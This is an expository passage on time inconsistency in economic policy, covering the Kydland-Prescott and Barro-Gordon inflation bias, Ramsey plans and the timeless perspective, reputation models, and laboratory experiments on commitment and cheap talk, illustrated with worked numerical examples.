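Here u_n is the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that prevails when people have predicted inflation correctly, and c measures the effect of a surprise. The central bank wants inflation to be near a target π* and unemployment near a target u*, which is below the natural rate. Its loss is

b(π − π*)² + (u − u*)²,

where b measures how much it dislikes inflation away from the target.

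Under discretion, the central bank treats π_e as a fact. Raising inflation slightly increases the first part of the loss at a rate of 2b(π − π*) and reduces the second at a rate of 2c(u − u*), so it raises inflation until

b(π − π*) = c(u − u*).

People know what the central bank wants. In Barro and Gordon's account, they form expectations by solving the problem the bank will face. There can then be no systematic surprises, so π equals π_e and unemployment equals u_n. Putting u_n into the condition above gives

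π = π* + (c/b)(u_n − u*).

The second term is the inflation bias, the extra average inflation that brings no lasting fall in unemployment. It is larger if surprises have a strong effect on unemployment, if the central bank wants unemployment far below the natural rate, or if it doesn't mind inflation much. (For this last reason, some economists would appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.)

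A central bank that can commit chooses expected and actual inflation together. Higher inflation then does not lower unemployment, because it raises expected inflation, π_e, by the same amount, so the bank chooses π*.

Suppose a laboratory game has, in arbitrary units, u_n = 140, u* = 120, π* = 40, b = 1/2 and c = 1. The inflation bias is then 2 × 20 = 40, so inflation under discretion is 80.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
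|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment to the target | 40 | 40 | 140 | 400 |
| People believe the promise and the bank breaks it | 40 | 53.3 | 126.7 | 133 |
| Discretion | 80 | 80 | 140 | 1,200 |
| People expect 80 but the bank delivers 40 | 80 | 40 | 180 | 3,600 |

If people trust the bank to deliver inflation of 40, it does best by choosing 53.3, which cuts its loss from 400 to 133. If people expected 53.3, it would choose 62.2, and if they expected 62.2, it would choose a still higher rate. The bank has no reason to exceed expectations only once people expect 80, where the harm from more inflation outweighs any gain from surprising them. Unemployment is then the same as under the commitment, but inflation is twice as high. The bank's loss is 800 greater as a result, and this difference is the value of commitment.

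The last row shows why the central bank can't solve the problem just by returning to its target. If people still expect 80, an inflation rate of 40 raises unemployment to 180 and triples the loss.

Estimates of how much inflation this mechanism would cause in practice depend heavily on the model. *Discretionary Monetary Policy in the Calvo Model* (Van Zandweghe and Wolman, 2011) uses a more detailed model in which firms adjust their prices only occasionally. With the paper's baseline numbers, inflation under discretion settles above 8 per cent, but this result varies greatly with the model's assumptions about the economy's structure.

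### A promise whose benefits come first

Monetary policy can be time inconsistent even when unemployment plays no part. In *On the Time Consistency of Optimal Policy in a Monetary Economy*, Calvo (1978) found that when people have perfect foresight and the government has only distorting taxes, the government's best monetary policy is bound to be time inconsistent.

In *Ramsey Plan for Calvo's Model*, Sargent and Yang (2024) study a version of the model with a benevolent government. When people expect prices to fall, they hold more purchasing power as money, which makes them better off. The government can make prices fall by collecting money in taxes and destroying it, but the taxes do some harm.

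Inflation in any year depends on money growth in that year and in every later one. With the numbers Sargent and Yang use in their graphs, this year's money growth has a weight of 1/2, next year's 1/4, the year after's 1/8, and so on. If the government promises to destroy more money in future, people expect lower inflation and benefit at once, before anyone pays the extra taxes this requires.

The best plan therefore starts gently. With these numbers, the solution to the equations is for the government to shrink the money supply by about 6.4 per cent in the first period and eventually by about 11.5 per cent a period. Prices fall by 8.2 per cent at first and by 11.5 per cent in the long run. But by the time the heavier taxes are due, the government has already had the early benefits. If it could plan afresh, it would go back to 6.4 per cent and promise to do more later.

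If each government chooses only its own money growth and takes its successors' choices as given, prices fall by about 7.1 per cent in every period. This is the equilibrium under discretion. It has too little deflation here because each government bears the full cost of its taxes but ignores the benefit that earlier generations of money-holders got from expecting them.

A government may be able to remove some temptations by changing what its successors inherit. Surprise inflation is attractive to an indebted government because it reduces the real value of debt fixed in money terms. In the model of Persson, Persson and Svensson (2006), each government can choose the mix and repayment dates of the ordinary and inflation-indexed debt it leaves to its successor so that the gain from a little surprise inflation exactly equals the loss. The successor then has no reason to depart from the best plan.

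### Leadership games over time

Time inconsistency also arises among firms. The leader in Stackelberg's duopoly wants to revise its output once the follower has responded. Kydland found the same problem in a market with one dominant firm and several smaller ones that compete over many periods.

Control theorists had noticed this problem earlier. Lü, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, credit Simaan and Cruz with showing in 1973 that the leader's best strategy in a game with several periods may no longer be best when the later periods arrive. Lü and colleagues study games in continuous time, and they test a solution by stopping the game at some later moment and solving it again from the position it has reached. The solution is time consistent if the new plan matches the rest of the old one.

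In one example, two players push a quantity up or down, and the leader tries to keep both its own effort and the quantity's distance from zero small. The equations for the leader's best plan include an extra variable, y, which reflects the leader's interest in influencing what the follower does in anticipation of later moves. y starts at zero because the follower hasn't yet acted on any expectations that the leader would need to meet. If the plan were time consistent, y would also be zero at every later moment, since the leader could treat any of them as a new start. The equations would then imply that the leader never makes any effort and that the quantity is always zero. This contradicts the assumption that the quantity doesn't start at zero, so the plan can't be time consistent.

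Simaan and Cruz proposed an alternative, the feedback Stackelberg solution. To find it, one solves the last period as a leadership game on its own, then works backwards. The leader still moves first within each period but can't commit to what it will do in later ones. This solution is the counterpart of Kydland and Prescott's discretionary policy, and it is time consistent by construction.

Continuous time has no second-to-last period to work back to, so theorists had split time into short intervals and let their length shrink to zero, without proving that this was valid. Lü and colleagues derive the same equations in another way for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In their model, the follower has a best response to any linear strategy the leader might adopt, including those the leader doesn't use in equilibrium. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a solution exists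 however long the game lasts. Earlier existence results had required a short game or random disturbances that the players couldn't influence.

### Do central banks really want to surprise people?

Some economists accept the algebra of the inflation bias but doubt that it describes central banks. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, argued in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that central bankers don't try to push unemployment below the natural rate. Bennett McCallum argued in 1995 that a central bank that understands that surprises are futile can just stop trying to create them.

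If Blinder is right, u* equals u_n and the formula gives no inflation bias. Kydland and Prescott's general result allows for this. When inflation is at its target and unemployment is where the central bank wants it, a small change in expected inflation does not affect the bank's loss, so the bank has no need to influence expectations.

But the public also has to know what the bank wants. Suppose the central bank in the numerical example is content with unemployment of 140, but everyone believes it is aiming for 120 and therefore expects inflation of 80. Delivering inflation of 40 would raise unemployment to 180. The bank's best choice is inflation of about 67, with unemployment of about 153. Inflation is then well above the bank's target, even though the bank never wanted to surprise anyone.

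McCallum's suggestion is harder to fit into the model. If the central bank does want unemployment of 120 and people expect inflation of 40, it does 267 units worse that year by keeping to the target than by breaking its promise. Knowing that surprises can't work on average doesn't remove this year's gain. The bank needs another reason to keep its promise, such as concern about what people will expect next year, and whether that is enough depends on how the game repeats.

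The high inflation of the 1970s doesn't prove that policymakers gave in to this temptation. The Nobel committee's summary of Kydland and Prescott's work, quoted in the lecture notes on Fischer's model, says their analysis explained the failure to combat that inflation. But a central bank could also have produced high inflation by aiming for the natural rate of unemployment and underestimating it.

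Blinder's objection is a good reason not to assume that every central bank with discretion has an inflation bias, but it weakens the wider theory much less. Barro and Gordon point out that surprise inflation can also raise government revenue, a motive that remains even if the bank is satisfied with the natural rate. Calvo's government has no unemployment target, and the examples of flood plains, patents and taxes on capital don't depend on one either.

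### Best from which date?

Another objection is to calling the announced policy "best". Economists usually compare discretion with the Ramsey plan, which is the plan that is optimal from the date when the authority makes it. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, collect several reasons for unease about this standard. One is that the choice of starting date can be arbitrary, and they quote the economist Lars Svensson's question, "What is special about date zero?"

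In the inflation example, suppose the central bank makes its plan just after firms and workers have settled this year's wages, expecting inflation of 40. Its best plan is then inflation of 53.3 this year and 40 in every later year. If it made a new plan next year, after the next round of wage settlements, the best plan would again be 53.3 for that year and 40 afterwards. Similarly, the best plan for taxing capital often starts with very high rates, because the capital already exists, and then moves towards zero. Brendon and Ellison describe this promise as "zero taxes, but not yet", and suspect that a simpler one would do more to shape people's expectations.

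The long-run results of such a plan can also be unattractive in themselves. In some models of social insurance, the plan that is best at date zero gives people strong incentives by letting good and bad luck have lasting effects. Under common assumptions, almost everyone's consumption eventually falls towards zero while a tiny minority prospers, even though the planner wanted to maximise total welfare.

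Michael Woodford proposed a way to avoid treating the starting date as special. Under his "timeless perspective", the authority skips the early phase of the Ramsey plan and follows its long-run policy from the start. This is the plan it would have chosen if it had committed in the distant past. In the inflation example, this means inflation of 40 every year, which is also the best constant rate.

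Brendon and Ellison, however, argue that the long-run part of a Ramsey plan is generally worse than some other available policy when judged from every period. The version of Calvo's model above illustrates this. The table uses Sargent and Yang's numbers to show average welfare per period, measured as a gain over keeping prices constant, with later periods weighted less.

| Policy | Fall in prices per period | Gain (thousandths of a unit) |
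|---|---|---|
| Ramsey plan from date zero | 8.2%, rising to 11.5% | 25.7 |
| Best constant rate | 10% | 25.0 |
| Timeless perspective | 11.5% | 24.4 |
| Discretion | 7.1% | 23.0 |

The Ramsey plan does best when judged from date zero, but much of its advantage comes in the early periods. Once it reaches its long-run rate, people gain 24.4 a period, the same as under the timeless perspective but less than the 25.0 a period they would gain from a constant fall of 10 per cent.

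Brendon and Ellison therefore look for policies that an authority could defend by the same standard at any date, even if no single date makes them optimal. They rule out a policy if another would be better judged from the present and from every later period. They also rule it out if it is inferior within some narrower set of options on which the authority would never want to change its mind. An authority that learns something new about the economy in period 60 can then choose again by the same standard, without asking what it would have promised in period zero.

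None of this justifies discretion, since both constant policies in the table do better than discretion in every period. Brendon and Ellison also assume that the authority has some way to commit, but they disagree with the Ramsey approach about which policy it should commit to.

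## Reputation as a substitute for commitment

Central banks, tax authorities and inspectors deal with the public repeatedly, so breaking a promise today may change what people expect tomorrow. Economists have given two explanations of how this could make an authority keep its word. In the first, everybody knows what the authority wants, and people expect the worst from it after it breaks a promise. In the second, people are unsure what kind of authority they face and learn from what it does.

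### Losing trust after a broken promise

Suppose the central bank from the inflation example gets a score each year of

6000 − 2(u − 120)² − (π − 40)²,

where u is unemployment and π is inflation. Duffy and Heinemann (2021), in *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, used this formula in a laboratory game, with random shocks that we can leave out here. If people expect inflation of 40 and the bank delivers it, the bank earns 5,200. If it surprises them with 53.3, it earns about 5,733. If people expect 80, the best it can do is deliver 80, which earns 3,600.

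A surprise therefore gains the bank 533 points once. Suppose people then expect 80 in every later year, whatever the bank announces. The bank delivers 80, so their distrust is justified, and it loses 1,600 points a year. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a point earned next year. The future loss is worth 1600(d + d² + ...), or 1600d/(1 − d), which is at least 533 if d is at least 1/4. If the distrust lasts only one year, the loss is 1600d and d must be at least 1/3. In the laboratory game, each round had a one-in-six chance of being the last, so d was 5/6, well above both thresholds.

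In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) introduced the comparison between a central bank's gain from breaking its promise and the discounted future loss from the distrust that follows, which lasts one period. They call the gain the temptation and the loss the enforcement. In their main example, the ideal inflation rate is zero and the bank values every extra point of surprise inflation equally. The temptation to abandon zero inflation then equals next year's loss before discounting, so any discounting makes the ideal promise unenforceable.

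The bank can still make a less ambitious promise, because the temptation shrinks faster than the enforcement as the promised rate rises towards the discretionary rate. In Barro and Gordon's example, the lowest rate the bank can credibly promise is (1 − d)/(1 + d) times the discretionary rate. That is about 5 per cent of the discretionary rate when d is 0.9 and a third when d is 1/2. The same is true of the laboratory numbers if the bank is impatient enough. When d is 1/5 and distrust lasts a year, a promise of 40 is not credible but a promise of 50 is. Breaking the promise of 50 would gain the bank 300 points now and lose it 1,500 next year, which are worth 300 today.

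Barro and Gordon also let the value of surprise inflation vary, because a government has more use for it in a war or a recession. If people form their expectations before they know whether there will be an emergency, the best credible rule has high inflation in emergencies and, in quiet years, lower inflation than people expect. The restraint in quiet years causes a mild recession, but without it people would expect more inflation on average, and the bank would get less from a surprise in an emergency.

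### Savers who never set out to punish

Chari and Kehoe apply the argument to taxes on capital. None of the small savers in their model has any reason to punish the government, but their expectations can depend on its record. If the government confiscates capital once, people stop saving because they expect it to do so again. With nothing saved, the government loses nothing by keeping the confiscatory rate, so the expectation is correct.

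This collapse is also the worst equilibrium in the model, which gives Chari and Kehoe an exact test of what a government can achieve without commitment. They call an outcome sustainable if it meets two conditions. First, households must choose what is best for them given the taxes, and the government's budget must balance. Second, at every date, the government must do at least as well by continuing as by taking the largest possible one-time gain and living with the collapse from then on. If the threat of collapse can't sustain a policy, no other threat can, because people have no worse response that would make sense for them to carry out.

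The village government from the previous section shows how the test works. Each peasant ends up with 350 beans if the government keeps to its harvest tax of 45 per cent, 380 if it breaks the promise after planting, and 160 if nobody trusts it. Breaking the promise gains 30 beans once and loses 190 in every later year, so the promise is sustainable if 190d/(1 − d) is at least 30, where d is the discount factor. That requires a discount factor of only about 0.14. In Chari and Kehoe's numerical example, the policy that would be best with commitment is sustainable if the discount factor is at least about 0.1.

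The result depends on savers not seeing one another's choices. If they could, one person's failure to save could set off the collapse, and that threat could make the members of a patient population save and work more than they would otherwise choose. *Credible public policy* (Stokey, 1991) develops a slightly different general framework for the same kind of problem.

### Too many equilibria

The threat of distrust can support good policy, but it can also support many other policies. With the laboratory numbers, a discount factor of 5/6 and permanent distrust after any breach, every constant inflation rate from 5 to 80 is an equilibrium. At 80, people correctly ignore all promises. Barro and Gordon deal with this by letting the bank announce the best enforceable rate at the start and assuming that private agents "follow along". But the announcement is cheap talk, and nothing in the model makes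 people believe it. They also admit that they have no satisfactory way to say how long distrust will last.

A related difficulty is that the model assumes thousands of separate firms and workers all lose trust at once, but does not explain how they settle on the same response. Suppose that after a breach only a quarter of them expect inflation of 80 next year, while the rest still expect 40. The average expectation is then 50, the bank's best choice is 60, and it earns 5,400, more than the 5,200 it would have earned by keeping its word. The bank therefore gains in both years. With these numbers, more than a third of the public has to lose trust before the bank does worse in the second year by having broken its word.

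People may also lose trust more gradually. In Bianchi and Melosi's model in *Constrained Discretion and Central Bank Transparency*, expectations stay anchored if the central bank relaxes its fight against inflation only briefly, but people become pessimistic about future policy if it does so for a long time.

How long people should distrust the authority after an apparent breach depends on how well they can see what it did. If they see it perfectly, permanent distrust is the most effective threat and does no harm, because the authority never provokes it. If inflation also depends on luck, people can't always distinguish a breach from an accident. They still have to withdraw their trust after bad enough results, or the authority could blame every breach on luck. Trust then breaks down from time to time even though the authority has done nothing wrong, which makes permanent distrust very harmful.

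Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, uses a model by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe to show how the public's ability to check a policy can affect which policy a central bank chooses. The bank can announce a path for the exchange rate, which anyone can check, or a growth rate for the money supply, which people have to infer from inflation. A bank that could commit would choose whichever gave steadier inflation, but one that relies on its reputation may prefer the exchange rate even if inflation is somewhat less steady, because the public can't mistake bad luck for a broken promise.

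Finally, the threat of distrust fails if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last year the bank has no future trust to protect, so it chooses 80 if people expect 80, and they do. Nothing it does in the year before can change that, so it has no reason for restraint then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain ending weakens the threat much less, since Barro and Gordon can treat it as a lower discount factor.

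Reinhard Selten made this unravelling famous in 1978 with the chain-store paradox, which Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, treats as the standard case. A chain of shops faces a possible competitor in each of several towns, one after another. The chain won't start a price war in the last town, because it would cost more than it gains there. By the same reasoning it won't fight in any earlier town, even though fighting the first entrant looks like a sensible way to scare off the others.

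### Doubt about the authority's type

Two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, proposed a way out of the paradox in 1982. Suppose the competitors think there is a small chance that the chain's managers enjoy price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early entrants, because giving in would reveal that it is ordinary. *Time-Consistent Policy*, a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, similarly describes the idea of reputation, applied to governments, as more appealing when people are uncertain and learning.

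MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* sets out the usual model, in which one long-lived player privately knows whether it is a rational type, which weighs present against future payoffs, or a commitment type, which follows a fixed strategy whatever happens. This player faces a series of opponents who each care only about the current period. Small savers and wage-setters fit this description well enough even if they live a long time, because none of them can influence future policy.

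David Backus and John Driffill applied the idea to inflation in 1985. Suppose, using the laboratory numbers, that the game has two years left and people think there is an even chance that the bank is a type that always delivers 40. In the final year a rational bank will choose 60. People don't know which type they face, so they expect the average, 50, and a rational bank earns 5,400. If it had broken its promise the year before, people would know its type and expect 80, and it would earn only 3,600. Its reputation is worth 1,800 points in the final year, far more than the 533 it could gain by surprising people a year earlier. Unless it discounts the future very heavily, it keeps its promise until the last year, even though everyone knows when the game will end.

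Doubt hurts a bank that really is committed. In the final year people expect 50 and the bank delivers 40, so unemployment rises to 150.

Much smaller doubts are enough if the game is long. In the quality game, a customer buys if the chance of high quality is at least 1/2, and low quality always gives the seller 1 more than high quality. A rational seller therefore supplies low quality in the last period, so customers buy then only if they believe the chance that the seller is the commitment type is at least 1/2. One period earlier, 1/4 is enough, because a rational seller will then supply high quality with a high enough probability to keep them buying. The required chance halves with each earlier period. If customers initially believe there is a 1 per cent chance that the seller always supplies high quality, and everyone sees the quality in each period, a reasonably patient seller supplies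 high quality in the first 93 periods of a 100-period game.

### What a patient leader can guarantee itself

The calculation for 100 periods describes one equilibrium. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proves a stronger result for games with no end date, that doubt about the leader's type guarantees the leader a minimum payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

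Suppose again that customers see a 1 per cent chance that the seller is a commitment type, who always supplies high quality. A rational seller can imitate that type by supplying high quality in every period. A customer refuses to buy only if they think the chance of high quality is no more than 1/2. If the seller then supplies it anyway, Bayes' rule divides the belief in the commitment type by the chance the customer gave to high quality, which at least doubles the belief because that chance was at most 1/2.

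The belief at least doubles with each refusal, so it is at least 2 per cent after the first, 4 per cent after the second and 64 per cent after the sixth. High quality never lowers it, so it doesn't fall in periods when customers buy. Once customers are at least 64 per cent sure that the seller always supplies high quality, they must think it more likely than not that they will get it this time, and none of them refuses again. Customers can therefore refuse at most six times, although the refusals may be spread over many years.

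The seller gets 0 when it supplies high quality and the customer refuses, and 2 when the customer buys. The worst case for the seller is that all six refusals come at the start. Its average discounted payoff is then 2d⁶, where d is the discount factor. This is about 1.06 when d is 0.9, and 1.88 when d is 0.99. The seller might do better with another strategy, but no equilibrium can give it less, because it could always imitate the commitment type.

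In general, if customers initially give the commitment type a chance μ, the number of refusals can't exceed ln μ / ln(1/2). A one-in-a-million chance allows 19 refusals instead of six. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, organises the general proof around the same count, the number of periods in which the other players thought the commitment action unlikely. For any fixed starting belief, however small, the guarantee approaches 2, the seller's payoff from committing to high quality outright, as the seller becomes more patient, because a fixed number of bad periods then matters less.

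This removes some of the equilibria that remain under the threat of distrust. If everyone were certain that the seller was rational, customers could refuse and the seller could supply low quality for ever, giving the seller a payoff of 1. With a 1 per cent doubt and a patient seller, this is no longer an equilibrium.

The seller's best commitment in this game was an even mixture of high and low quality, with a payoff of 5/2. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) extends the argument to such mixtures and to noisy observation. If the outcomes people see are enough to identify the leader's strategy statistically, then for almost all payoffs a patient leader gets about what it would from its best public commitment, pure or mixed.

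### Where the guarantee fails

The argument works only if the leader has a chance to surprise people. Levine and Fudenberg warn that the result changes when the players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies of the leader may then look the same. If customers see the quality only when they buy, a customer who refuses to buy learns nothing, the belief never rises, and refusals can go on for ever. The ruler who taxes harvests has the same problem, because if the peasants plant nothing, he can't show them that he would have taken only 40 per cent.

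The leader also has to survive the refusals. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that a successful currency attack could topple a central bank, leaving it no later periods in which to benefit from its reputation. A guarantee of at most six refusals is of little use to an authority that would be removed after the second.

Imperfect observation also causes reputations to fail, but more slowly. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in 2004 that it must eventually destroy a reputation for being a type that one is not. Suppose reports of quality are right nine times in ten, and customers are 99 per cent sure that the seller is the commitment type. A bad report is then probably a mistake, and it reduces their belief only to about 92 per cent even if they think a rational seller would certainly have supplied low quality. The seller can therefore cheat with little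 damage to its reputation. But it will be tempted again, the bad reports will build up, and in the long run customers will learn that it is not the commitment type. This doesn't contradict the payoff guarantee, which concerns the leader's average payoff as seen from the start. A very patient leader can keep a good reputation for so long that the eventual collapse hardly affects that average.

Officials also leave, and one who will retire next year and doesn't care about a successor's reputation is already in the last period. If the public expects the job to pass between different types of people, a good official can't earn full trust. Stokey studies a government that switches at random between a farsighted type and one that thinks only of the present. In the inflation example, suppose people settle wages knowing that there is a one-in-four chance of a short-sighted official and that a farsighted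 one would deliver 40. The short-sighted official would choose 56, so people expect 44. When the farsighted one delivers 40, unemployment rises to 144. In Stokey's model, the farsighted government has to distort its policy to make up for what the other type might do. If the short-sighted type is likely enough, a simple rule that binds both types does better.

The guarantee also reveals little about how trust will develop from year to year. In *Credible Reforms*, Xandri (2016) studies a government with low credibility that has made a reform to remove its temptation to break promises, but can't prove that the reform worked. The government can build a reputation by repeatedly dealing with the public, and may have to give up some discretion at first to win trust. But Xandri finds that the path of reputation in equilibrium is extremely sensitive to the model's assumptions.

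### Should an authority reveal its aims?

If a central bank gains from people's uncertainty about its type, it might do better not to publish its exact goals. Faust and Svensson's *Transparency and Credibility* reaches this conclusion in a model where people infer the bank's goals from the results of its policy. High inflation makes people think that the bank is aiming for high employment, so they expect more inflation, and this restrains the bank. If people could observe its goals directly, they would learn nothing new from high inflation, and the restraint would disappear. Faust and Svensson find that making the goals observable leads to the worst equilibrium.

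They reach the opposite conclusion about the inflation the bank was trying to produce. When people can distinguish it from inflation caused by bad luck, the bank's reputation responds more strongly to its actions. This is generally good for society, though often not for the bank.

*What Kind of Transparency?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2015) shows how this works in a single period. The central bank chooses a policy, and inflation depends on that policy and on economic conditions that only the bank knows. People see the policy before they form their expectations, as financial markets do when a central bank changes its interest rate. The bank gains γ from each point of surprise inflation and loses half the square of the gap between inflation and its target.

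Suppose people see the bank loosen its policy. If they know its target, they conclude that conditions called for looser policy and don't expect more inflation, so the bank can surprise them cheaply. If they don't know its target, they suspect that it wants more inflation, and their expectations rise. This makes surprises less rewarding. In equilibrium, inflation exceeds the target by

γ × C/(C + A),

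where C is the variance of the conditions, as the public sees it, and A is the variance of the target. If people know the target, A is zero and the excess is γ. If they are equally unsure about both, it is half as large. If they know the conditions, C is zero and there is no excess inflation. Frankel and Kartik therefore favour openness about how policy affects the economy but not necessarily about the bank's aims. They suggest that this might justify the European Central Bank's loosely worded aim of inflation "below, but close to, 2%".

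Hiding the policy itself increases the excess in their model, because noise in what people observe adds to C. If the noise is as large as each of the other two uncertainties, the excess rises from half of γ to two-thirds of it. Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer had argued in 1986 that such secrecy can be useful, because it lets a bank save its surprises for when they are most valuable.

Secrecy about aims also has drawbacks. It makes inflation harder to predict, and if the bank wants output near a particular level instead of as high as possible, secrecy can make both output and inflation less stable. Frankel and Kartik find that in that case a little uncertainty about aims helps only if the bank's credibility problem is large compared with the public's uncertainty about conditions. If the bank could commit to its target, secrecy would not help. If a bank does not want to surprise anyone but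 people think it does, as in the earlier example, convincing them of its real aim would bring inflation down to its target.

*Transparency and Reputation* examines the publication of central bank forecasts, which exposes weak banks. But markets may react so badly to secrecy that even a weak bank prefers to publish when no law requires it.

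## Laboratory tests of commitment, promises and reputation

The repeated inflation game has many equilibria, and theory doesn't determine which one will occur. Historical data don't easily settle the question either, because countries often change how they run monetary policy when they have lost control of expectations. Several economists have therefore paid students to play the game.

### Inflation as water in a container

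Duffy and Heinemann, whose scoring formula the previous section used, gave students instructions about two containers of water. They left out the words "inflation", "unemployment" and "central bank" because they worried that students might, for example, dislike raising unemployment even when it earned them more. Container 1 stood for unemployment and started each round with between 120 and 160 units of water, 140 on average. Container 2 stood for inflation and started empty.

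Each group had one policymaker and four forecasters. The forecasters guessed how much water Container 2 would hold at the end of the round, and the computer added water equal to their average guess to Container 1. The policymaker saw the result and moved up to 80 units from Container 1 to Container 2. A random amount of up to 40 units, 20 on average, then also flowed from Container 1 to Container 2.

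The policymaker scored best with 120 units left in Container 1 and 40 in Container 2. The forecasters scored best when they guessed correctly, and everyone knew both scoring rules. A high average guess raised the amount in Container 1, just as high expected inflation raises unemployment unless the central bank produces that inflation.

After each round the game had a 5/6 chance of continuing, which in theory is high enough for reputation to hold inflation at 40. When a sequence of rounds ended, the computer formed new groups and picked new policymakers. Sessions averaged about six sequences and 34 rounds. Students' pay depended on two of the sequences, including their best, which gave policymakers a good reason to build trust in case a sequence ran long.

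The baseline treatment, discretion, worked as just described. Five other treatments changed one or two features:

- Under commitment, the policymaker moved the water first, and the forecasters saw how much before they guessed.
- Under cheap talk, the policymaker announced an amount beforehand but could then move a different one.
- Under policy transparency, the forecasters learned after each round how much water the policymaker had moved and how much had flowed by chance.
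- One treatment combined cheap talk with policy transparency.
- Under economic transparency, the forecasters saw how full Container 1 was before they guessed.

These six treatments involved 480 students in Berlin and Pittsburgh. In a seventh treatment, with 56 other students in Irvine, California, committees of three policymakers had to agree on one amount.

| Treatment | Mean inflation | Mean unemployment | Spread of unemployment | Payoff, early rounds | Payoff, late rounds |
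|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 45.1 | 140.2 | 16.6 | 87 | 92 |
| Discretion | 74.8 | 135.9 | 19.5 | 65 | 64 |
| Cheap talk | 69.4 | 129.4 | 17.7 | 91 | 73 |
| Policy transparency | 78.6 | 132.2 | 18.7 | 70 | 61 |
| Cheap talk and policy transparency | 77.9 | 132.3 | 19.0 | 71 | 63 |
| Economic transparency | 74.8 | 133.2 | 20.6 | 68 | 65 |
| Committees | 66.8 | 137.0 | 14.7 | 78 | 84 |

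The spread is the standard deviation. The last two columns show the policymaker's average payoff in the first and last 15 rounds of a session (12 in the combined treatment), as a percentage of the payoff in the best equilibrium. The one-shot equilibrium with inflation of 80 would give 66%, and an ideal commitment to 40 would give 96%.

Students playing policymakers who could commit moved an amount not significantly different from the 20 units that theory recommends, which produce average inflation of 40. In each of the other six treatments, policymakers moved significantly more, and inflation ended up closer to 80 than to 40. The amounts did not differ significantly among these six treatments.

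The opportunity to earn trust therefore achieved little by itself. One likely reason is that forecasters rewarded restraint only weakly. In the baseline treatment, a 10-unit fall in inflation lowered a forecaster's next guess by only about 2.3 units. Chance produced part of the inflation they saw, so a low figure was poor evidence of the policymaker's restraint. But this randomness can't be the whole explanation, because inflation was no lower when forecasters could see exactly what the policymaker had done.

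### Promises that worked for a while

Policymakers who could make announcements tried to convince the forecasters that inflation would be low, and the forecasters partly believed them. Forecasts rose by 0.41 units for every extra unit a policymaker announced, compared with 0.94 units for every extra unit a policymaker actually moved under commitment.

The forecasts were too low on average, so inflation kept surprising people. Unemployment averaged 129, closer to the policymaker's goal of 120 than to the natural rate of 140. Policymakers' payoffs were not significantly below those under commitment, even though inflation was 24 units higher.

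This is weak evidence that promises can replace commitment. Each treatment had only eight independent sets of players, and payoffs under cheap talk were not significantly above those under plain discretion either. The gain also depended on misleading the forecasters, who learned from experience. Payoffs under cheap talk fell from 91 per cent of the best equilibrium in the early rounds to 73 per cent in the late rounds, when they were not significantly different from payoffs in the other treatments without commitment.

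Forecasters gave announcements only about half as much weight when they could compare them with actions. Inflation averaged 78.6 with policy transparency alone and 77.9 when policymakers could also make announcements, although policy transparency should have made good behaviour easier to sustain. Economic transparency reduced the forecasters' earnings. Forecasters who saw the news about Container 1 disagreed about how the policymaker would react to it, and they forecast less accurately than students who had not seen it.

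People may also respond weakly to announcements for reasons other than distrust. In Kryvtsov and Petersen's (2019) *Central Bank Communication That Works*, a computer played the central bank, so no human policymaker was tempted to mislead anyone. Announcing the direction of past interest-rate changes reduced the volatility of individual price forecasts by about a third and of spending forecasts by about two-thirds. Announcing future rate changes, or how long the rate would stay unchanged, had roughly half the effect. The benefit came mainly from the less accurate forecasters, who seem to have found a simple statement about the recent past easier to use.

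### Flexibility that policymakers used badly

In theory, discretion causes an inflation bias but steadies unemployment, because the policymaker can respond to shocks that hit after people have formed their expectations. In Duffy and Heinemann's game, the spread of unemployment should have been 12.2 under discretion and 16.3 under commitment, but it was 19.5 under discretion and 16.6 under commitment. A policymaker with discretion would have done better by always moving the same amount, whatever the shock, provided that forecasts also stayed constant.

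Policymakers responded to shocks in the right direction but too cautiously. In the baseline treatment they offset about 28 per cent of a shock, when the best response was to offset two-thirds. Forecasts also varied more than theory predicts, and the strategy changed with each new policymaker.

The committee results suggest that turnover matters. Committee members kept the same role and the same colleagues throughout the session, and unemployment varied less under them than in any other treatment, including commitment. They also earned slightly more than single policymakers with discretion. It is hard to tell whether these differences came from discussion or from longer experience in the job. Only one of the eight committees came close to the best equilibrium, and the other seven chose policies much like those of single policymakers. So commitment still did better on inflation, but its advantage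 in steadying unemployment may disappear when the same officials stay in office.

### Peasants and dictators

Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters (1995), in *Commitment versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game*, tested a version of the harvest tax on pairs of players, one acting as a peasant and the other as a dictator. The dictator set the tax before the peasant planted under commitment, and afterwards under discretion. Players met different partners at random, so nobody could build a reputation.

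A full harvest was always worth $1, but the value of the peasant's initial beans varied. If they were worth 50 cents, for example, theory predicts that the two players would together earn $1 with commitment and 50 cents without it. Commitment raised total earnings significantly, but by less than predicted. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) report in *The Political Coase Theorem* that total earnings were higher than theory predicts under discretion and lower under commitment. Some peasants must therefore have planted even though a selfish dictator would have taken everything, and others must have held back even though a binding tax made planting worthwhile.

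Fairness could explain the second result. The dictator's best binding tax takes the whole gain from planting, so a peasant who resents the tax loses nothing by storing instead of planting, and the dictator then gets nothing.

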